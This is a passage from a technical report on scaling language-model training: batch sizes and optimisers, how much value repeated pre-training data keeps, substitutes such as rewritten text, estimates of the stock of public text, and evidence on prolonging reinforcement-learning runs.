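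The team then trained OLMo 1B in three ways, each on 608 billion tokens of pre-training and 50 billion of mid-training. In the warm-up run, the batch size doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. In the table, the step counts in italics are calculated from the batch sizes. The last column shows the loss on correct answers to standard test questions, in bits per byte. Lower is better in all three loss columns.

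| Run | Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Loss after pre-training | Loss after mid-training | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 4.2 | *157,000* | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warm-up | 4.2, 8.4, then 16.8 | *89,000* | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Large batch | 16.8 | *39,000* | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Warm-up saved 43% of the steps and ended with the lowest training loss. The evidence that it does no harm is weaker than this suggests, because the team ran each version only once and the differences in loss were small. After mid-training, the three training losses were within 0.0073 of one another, less than the 0.01 that the same team had treated as noise when measuring the critical batch size. The small-batch run did best on the test answers. The large-batch run took a quarter of the steps and finished with a training loss only 0.002 higher than the small-batch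 run's, but it did clearly worse on the test answers.

Two of the team's findings fit poorly with earlier work. The gradient noise scale, which OpenAI had used in choosing batch sizes for GPT-3, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to its assumptions of plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, neither of which holds for language models. The levelling-off is also hard to reconcile with a critical batch size that keeps growing with the square root of the data. The two quantities are not quite the same, since the team measured the critical batch size at individual moments in training, while the square-root law applies to a whole run, including its early steps. The team leaves open whether its curve would produce the square-root law.

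### Optimisers that tolerate larger batches

The critical batch size also depends on how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found that critical batch sizes were much larger with Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately, than with plain gradient descent. AdamW, a variant of Adam, later became the standard optimiser for language models, and the Cerebras team's experiments and Schaipp's fits are all based on it.

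Some newer optimisers, including Muon, treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix instead of a list. Muon adjusts each update so that no single direction in the matrix dominates. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon beat AdamW at every batch size on a model with 320 million parameters, and by more at larger batch sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon also reached a target loss sooner than AdamW on a model with 1 billion parameters. The same paper warns against finding the critical batch size by looking for a bend in a curve, because the curve can have several bends or show diminishing returns from the start.

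The largest test, Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), compared AdamW with Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. With Muon and SOAP, training stayed stable and model quality held at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. At that batch size, a run on 3 trillion tokens would take 30,000 steps.

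Part of this tolerance may come from the mixture-of-experts design. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the router sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, so if tokens are spread evenly, each expert gets only about 1.2 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The parameters that every token passes through still get the full batch, and Khona and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser matters most for these parameters.

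It is too early to say which optimiser is best. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo (an older relative of SOAP) and Muon. They also tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a larger batch. When they trained an image classifier, the rule that had worked best for language models did no better than leaving the settings unchanged. Tuning matters throughout this literature because a badly tuned large-batch run makes the critical batch size look smaller than it is.

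Their last experiment suggests why a single noise scale might fail. They raised the batch size of a run from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through, which left its loss higher than that of a run that kept small batches. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curves most sharply. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap in loss over the next stretch of training. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. Much of the harm from a large batch therefore comes from a tiny part of the model's parameter space, which an average over all parameters can easily miss.

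Measured limits on batch size vary between studies. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, in training on 10.4 billion tokens, the best loss with a batch of 2 million tokens was within 0.004 of the loss with a batch of 256,000. The fit by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens for that amount of text.

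### How many steps a larger run needs

All these models were trained with far less compute than frontier models. The largest model in the Harvard-led study that separated data from model size took roughly 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about 1/200,000 of what Llama 3.1 405B used. The 3.3-billion-parameter model in *Power Lines* took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/19,000 of Llama's total. Nvidia's tests come closer, but even training its largest model on 3 trillion tokens would take only about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/250 of Llama's total.

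When fits are extrapolated this far, small differences between their exponents become large differences in steps. For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, Schaipp's fit gives an optimal batch of about 20 million tokens, close to the 16.8 million that Meta used at the end of training, and a run of about 800,000 steps. An earlier fit from DeepSeek, which Schaipp restates, gives a batch of about 100 million tokens and a run of about 150,000 steps.

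If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text, then a developer who trains at that size needs a number of steps that also grows with the square root of the text. A hundred times as much text would mean batches ten times as large and ten times as many steps. Under the Chinchilla rule, text grows with the square root of compute, so steps grow with the fourth root of compute. If compute rose fivefold a year, steps would rise by about 50% a year. If a developer kept the model the same size and spent all the extra compute on text, steps would slightly more than double each year.

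Some actual runs have taken fewer steps than the square-root rule gives, and others have taken more. For the amount of text used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule gives about ten times as many steps as GPT-3 took, but DeepSeek used only 3.7 times as many and enlarged its batches by more than the rule implies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 12 times as many steps as GPT-3, while the rule gives about seven.

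A developer who wants to finish sooner can buy more chips and raise the batch size above the critical value, but under the 2018 formula this can at most halve the number of steps needed at the critical batch size. In the worked example, the number of steps could fall from 100,000 towards a minimum of 50,000, while compute kept rising. Better optimisers may lower that minimum. Without them, a run on much more text needs more sequential steps, and each step has a minimum duration.

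## Experiments on repeating the same training data

Training for more steps usually requires more text. Once a developer runs out of new text, further steps have to repeat text the model has already been trained on. A step on repeated text takes as much compute as one on new text, but the model tends to learn less from it.

The measured loss in value from repeating text depends on the comparison. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each run on repeated text with two others. The first made a single pass over the same text, which shows whether a developer with no new text should keep training. The second processed the same number of tokens, all of them new, which shows how much performance was lost because new text was short. A run on repeated text can easily outperform the first and still do much worse than the second.

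### Four epochs and the effective-data formula

Most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating any data. In one earlier experiment, repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times clearly harmed performance. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole dataset instead. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs.

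In "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", the largest model was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on text held out from training was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, repeating the data for up to about four passes made no significant difference to scores.

The team summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

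effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. The team's fit put it at about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. Effective data replaces the token count in the Chinchilla formula.

| Epochs | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Value of the last pass |
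|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

However long training continues, repeating a dataset can never provide more benefit than 16 passes, each over the same amount of fresh data. Forty epochs provide the same benefit as 14.9 fresh passes but take 2.7 times as much compute.

The last row is probably too optimistic. Under this formula, an extra epoch can never make a model worse, but some of the team's models, including some trained for 44 epochs, got worse midway through training. The formula greatly underestimated their final loss. Most of the published results also lack repeat runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts 232 combinations of model size, unique data and total tokens in them, of which 214 were run only once.

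### When another epoch makes the model worse

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text rises, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for this to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

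D now counts every token processed, including repeats. A repeated token therefore helps as much as a new one but also adds to a penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger datasets. P is a fitted constant. The team trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and this formula matched the results much better than one based on effective data. It also better matched Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs of up to 64 epochs. In a version of the formula with more constants, each extra epoch did more damage than the last.

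The team then trained the models that were optimal under each formula for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

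This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that extra compute should go slightly more to epochs than to parameters. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27% smaller than the size given by the Chinchilla formula reached a lower loss. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice of method in the earlier analysis. But the test by Muennighoff and colleagues used over 400 times as much compute as theirs, so it is unclear which advice suits a large run.

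Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They estimated the value of repeated tokens from the measured losses of single-epoch runs rather than from a fitted formula. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. After eight epochs, the average repeated token had zero or negative value in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter, but was worth about 0.65 of a fresh token in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

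They also measured how many epochs it takes for the average repeated token to fall to half the value of a fresh one:

epochs = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the effective-data formula with R* = 15, the same point is at about 25 epochs for every run.

Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerated less repetition when the dataset stayed fixed. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. Repeating one chunk of the dataset several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out.

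According to the study's fit, if Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B for four epochs on 15.6 trillion unique tokens, its loss would have been only about 0.0013 bits per byte higher than with one epoch on four times as much unique text. That is less than the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. But this estimate is an extrapolation, because Llama 3.1 405B has over 1,000 times as many parameters as the largest model used in the fit.

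### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation discourages a model from memorising its training data. The usual method for language models is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was about 3.75.

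The team then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together. Their largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. With this tuning, loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest tested, which had 1.4 billion parameters. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. By extrapolation, the team estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

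Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, did better still. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each achieved a measured result that the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17, which the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by eight models of that size kept 83% of the benefit.

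These gains take a lot of compute. If each of the five large models made eight passes, together they used about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over 5,000 times the amount for 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The experiments were also small. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 78,000 times as much text as those 200 million tokens, and the team's largest test used only 1.6 billion. The team expects the gains to persist with more data, but they are extrapolating from four dataset sizes.

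Lovelace and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay helps, as raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from another form of regularisation. The limit of about four epochs therefore depends partly on the training recipe.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), ordinary next-token models did better at the compute budget set by the Chinchilla rule, but diffusion models overtook them after many more epochs.

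Ni, Liu and colleagues saw the same reversal at a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with a budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook a next-token model trained under matched settings.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion itself causes the gain. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to token dropout, which randomly removes tokens from the input. In its experiments, next-token models with dropout and weight decay did as well as diffusion models or better. Ni and colleagues had also added noise to next-token models, which helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models.

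### Rewritten text and other substitutes

A developer can also have a language model rewrite the text, so that later epochs contain new wording. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again used 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained a model with 300 million parameters on a mix of real and rewritten text. The model reached a loss of 3.41 on real web text, compared with 3.55 for the best result they could get by repetition with tuned regularisation.

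Training on the rewrites was worth having 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had almost stopped growing by 32 rewrites. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens but added only as much as about 96 million new tokens of web text would have. Inserting generated explanations into each document, making it one very long document, raised the gain to 1.80 times.

The rewriting model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that was not in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain the whole gain, but they did not train a rewriter on those 200 million tokens alone.

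*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested synthetic data in training runs of up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten text alone was not significantly better than ordinary web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixing either with web text worked much better than using the synthetic data alone.

Code can also make up for part of a shortage of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their training text with Python code without hurting scores on natural-language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the scaling formulas to cases where only one kind of text, such as mathematics, is scarce.

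### Long pre-training and fine-tuning

Long pre-training may also make a model harder to fine-tune, even without heavy repetition of data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was over 2% worse than that version on several standard benchmarks, and about level with one trained on 1.5 trillion.

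The team found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had received about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. Llama 3.1 405B received 39, so the effect is mainly a concern for small models trained for a very long time.

To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. They concluded that long pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any later change, including fine-tuning.

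In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute more of the damage to the falling learning rate. As the rate falls, a model can settle where the loss curves more sharply, so a later change of the same size to its weights does more harm. Their clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, which was trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning rose sharply once the decay began. They also found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of the original model's abilities.

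The authors acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Training length may also matter. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, but those trained longer were more fragile. Longer schedules also include more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate.

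Weight decay may help here too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models pre-trained with higher weight decay did better after fine-tuning, at each of three learning rates.

### The stock of public text

Epoch AI's main estimate, from June 2024, puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The researchers started with the web pages that search engines index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that 10–40% of this text was good enough for training after duplicates were removed, and then raised the total to allow for several epochs.

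They forecast that training runs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. By then, a compute-optimal run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the date would move to 2027.

Disclosed runs are roughly consistent with this forecast. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in 2026. Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 300 trillion tokens about two and a half years after DeepSeek's. Closed developers may already be using more data than DeepSeek did.

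The 2028 date already allows for repetition, so adding the benefit of four epochs would count it twice. Repetition raised the estimated stock by a factor of 2 to 5, which postpones exhaustion by 10 months to just under two years if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Even 40 epochs, generously assumed to be worth 14.9 epochs of fresh data, would postpone it by only about three years compared with no repetition.

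Chai and Xiong's results suggest that a factor of 2 to 5 is reasonable. When the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, the whole run is worth about 3.3 passes over fresh data at 20 tokens per parameter and 5.8 at 300. Better training recipes could postpone data exhaustion further. If the gains held at frontier scale, the 5.17-fold gain from ensembles would add almost another two years and the 1.8-fold gain from rewriting about eight months, but neither has been shown anywhere near that scale.

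Such forecasts can change considerably. In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later moved the date to 2028 because filtered web pages turned out to be better training data than they had assumed, and because of the evidence on repeating data.

Developers who run out of new text could still increase training compute for a time by training larger models on the same dataset. In a simple calculation from the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal training before progress levelled off. The calculation leaves out overfitting, which gets worse when a larger model repeats the same text.

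## Evidence on prolonging reinforcement learning

A shortage of new text limits RL less than pre-training, because in RL the model generates most of the text it learns from. The developer supplies questions (prompts) and a way to score the answers. The developer can reuse the same prompts for many steps, so the value of a longer run depends on how much the model still learns from repeated prompts.

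### One RL step and its cost

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 that learned to reason through RL alone. In each step, the training program draws a set of prompts, such as maths problems, and the model writes several answers to each one, called rollouts. Software scores every rollout, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code. The training program then updates the model to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely.

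DeepSeek's method judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The paper's supplement gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer right answers are, the more strongly the update reinforces each one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, although the rollouts took just as much compute.

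Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. For a dense model this gives, ignoring attention and the prompts themselves:

compute per RL step ≈ 8 × parameters × rollouts × tokens per rollout

Each additional model of the same size that processes the rollouts adds 2 to the factor of 8. DeepSeek used one such model, a reference copy, to keep the trained model from drifting too far.

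Rollout length can change a lot during a run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 2,048 rollouts per step, a step takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if rollouts average 2,000 tokens, and six times as much if they average 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, so its later steps took more compute than earlier ones.

FLOP counts also understate how much hardware RL occupies. In the standard setup of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of 80 chips generated rollouts and the other 16 updated the model. By the formula above, the 64 generating chips did a quarter of the arithmetic. If both groups were equally busy, each generating chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic per hour as each training chip. Generation is slow because each token depends on the one before it, so the chips spend much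 of their time fetching parameters from memory.

Research teams define a training "step" differently. DeepSeek counted each update of the model as one step, so when it generated 8,192 rollouts and split them into 16 batches of 512, that made 16 steps. In the main experiments of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a single step included generating 8,192 rollouts from 512 prompts and making four updates.

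### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 1.6 passes through its training questions. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Not all of this gain came from adding steps, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both the score and answer length then jumped.

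The run took about 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues calculate as 3.75% of the chip time for pre-training. It averaged 9.6 chip-hours per step, close to the 11.3 for a pre-training step of the same model. But a pre-training step processed 63 million tokens, while a reinforcement learning step with 512 answers of 8,000 tokens each would come to about 4 million.

If the average over the whole run was 8,000 tokens, RL used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the pre-training compute. The gap between this share and 3.75% would be large for any plausible average, so statements about RL's share of training should specify the unit.

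DeepSeek's better-known model, DeepSeek-R1, added training on examples of readable reasoning and a second stage of RL. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that, according to the company, training cost $294,000 on 512 chips. This figure cannot include pre-training, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts at about $5.3 million, at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the pre-training time.

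ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, tested whether a small model would keep improving if RL ran longer than usual. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the run stable, they penalised drift from a reference copy, periodically reset that copy, and took measures to keep the answers varied. The model improved a great deal and matched larger ones on some benchmarks. The team also reported that it used solution strategies the original model had not shown.

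That last claim is disputed. RL may teach a model new methods, or it may only make the model choose its existing methods more often. One test is to let the model attempt each problem many times. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, on maths problems for 200 of their larger steps. Its single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the original model solved 27 at least once and the trained model solved 25.

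A difference of two problems could easily be chance. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts instead rose from 34% to 51%. This increase does not prove that the model learned new methods, since RL can make a very rare success common enough to turn up in 1,024 attempts. The effect of RL seems to depend on the task and the starting model, and these runs were too short to show what ProRL's longer training did.

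### The 100,000-GPU-hour experiment

Khatri and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to predict the results of longer RL runs, using over 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these and, every 100 steps, measured the share of 16 answers to each that were right. They then fitted this pass rate R as a function of the compute C spent on RL:

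R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The formula describes one model trained on one fixed set of prompts.

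The team used short runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. These are some of its fits:

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 768 rollouts per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
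| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers both raised the performance ceiling, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. A developer who compared the runs early would therefore choose the settings with the lower ceiling. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising while the pass rate on held-out problems was still improving. The larger model performed best, and it passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute used to train the smaller one.

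The ceiling also depends on software details. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the generating and training chips had computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In the finished recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A ceiling fitted to a flawed recipe can therefore be well below what the model could reach.

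Some recipes broke down instead of levelling off. One modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. The team found that training usually became unstable when 10–15% of answers were cut off. With ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model in the standard setup, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to the rest. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. The fitted curve can be used to calculate how much of its eventual gain the model had made at each point.

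| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% |

The prediction was therefore easier than it sounds. The model had made 93% of its gain by halfway, so the curve had to predict only the next 5% of the gain. That is a rise of at most 3 percentage points, which assumes the pass rate started at zero. If it started above about 22%, the predicted rise is smaller than the team's own 2-point error margin for its ceilings.

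The result does rule out some alternatives. Researchers usually fit a power law to pre-training, but when the team fitted one to the same first half of this run, it gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% with the first 5,000 GPU-hours left out. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases. It correctly indicated that the run had little improvement left, and a developer who relied on it could have saved most of the second 50,000 GPU-hours.

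### How often the run repeated its prompts

It is unclear at first sight how many epochs those 7,400 steps made. The main text of the paper gives the batch size as 2,048 prompts. With about 52,000 prompts left for training, that would be some 290 epochs. But elsewhere the team counts batches in rollouts: its standard batch of 768 is 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and it lists 512, 768 and 2,048 side by side as values of the same setting. Read this way, the long run used 128 prompts per step:

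7,400 × 128 / 52,000 ≈ 18 epochs

This figure is much more likely, although the GPU time does not confirm it. Standard steps took about 1.5 GPU-hours early in training, so steps with a batch 2.7 times as large should have taken about 4, but the long run averaged 13.5. Longer answers may explain some of the difference. The literal reading fits no better, since it would imply about 64 GPU-hours per step.

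Eighteen is also an average, because ScaleRL permanently drops a prompt once the model has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time. The model therefore trained on easy problems less often than hard ones.

In pre-training, repeating data loses most of its value well before 18 epochs. RL should tolerate repetition better, because the model writes new answers on each pass and learns from those. The held-out pass rate did keep rising slowly until the end. But the team had no matching run on 950,000 different problems, so it's unclear whether any ceiling would come from the repeated prompts or from the model or method.

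### Saturating and log-linear fits

Cheng and colleagues tested the same S-shaped curve against a simpler log-linear one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a short range, and the team proves that both can approximate the same learning process locally.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 maths problems alone and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a curve to each run up to step 200, then continued training to step 350. This added 75% more steps but nearly doubled total compute, because the answers grew longer and a late step used up to a third more compute than an early one.

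The runs discussed so far make very different impressions depending on the column one reads.

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 1.6 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 7,400 | 2,048 | 15.2 million | 18 |
| Cheng and colleagues, maths only | 350 | 8,192 | 2.9 million | 3.7 |

The constants that Cheng and colleagues publish for the maths-only run give the following scores on AIME 2024. The last two rows extend the curves far beyond what the team tested.

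| Step | Saturating fit | Log-linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.7% | 33.8% |
| 350 | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| 20,000 | 37.9% | 69.9% |

If the saturating curve is right, a developer should stop within a few hundred steps and change something else. If the log-linear curve is right, more steps keep helping, but each further gain of 5.4 points requires doubling the total number of steps. That trend must eventually end, since no score can exceed 100%.

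Between steps 200 and 350, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run with added code levelled off, and the saturating curve tracked it better on two maths benchmarks, MATH500 and AIME, and on ACPBench, a test of planning. Predictions were fairly reliable for maths and for the average over benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings are not very reliable. For the maths-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the ceiling is 48.5% when the team measures training in GPU-hours but 38.0% when it uses steps. For the maths-only run on the same benchmark, the fit put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed, so the data did not show a ceiling.

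The log-linear fit from Cheng and colleagues doesn't contradict ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues trained long enough to reach the flat part of the curve and tested on problems from the same collection as the training set, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained for less than four epochs and tested on other benchmarks. The middle of an S-curve would also produce a log-linear fit over a short range, so the fit is weak evidence against a later ceiling.

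### Fixed prompt sets and growing collections of tasks

Some levelling off is inherent in training on a fixed set of prompts. Prompts the model answers correctly every time don't affect the update, and neither do prompts it never solves. As the model improves, it masters more prompts, so the useful part of the set shrinks, starting with the easiest. ScaleRL's rule for dropping mastered prompts saves compute but doesn't replace them.

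Adding new kinds of tasks can produce gains that more steps on the old tasks cannot. In the second stage of RL for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained the model on both reasoning problems and general requests. Its AIME 2024 score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, and Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to the large amount of reasoning RL the model had already had. Its score on Arena-Hard, which tests how well a model answers general requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%.

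Adding new tasks to training sometimes improves performance on old ones too. Cheng and colleagues' model trained on maths and code scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 at step 200, compared with 33.1% for maths alone. The maths-only run would need about 970 steps to reach 46.2% under the log-linear fit, and would never reach it under the saturating fit. However, this comparison rests on one run of each kind, and Khatri and colleagues saw no such benefit. When they added code to their training, the ceiling for maths was 0.595, within the error margin of the original 0.610.

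Broader training can also make a model worse at some tasks. The same maths-and-code model's score on a standard test of following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 56.7%. It solved coding-contest problems more often in a single attempt than before RL, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved only 228 of 377 at least once, down from 238.

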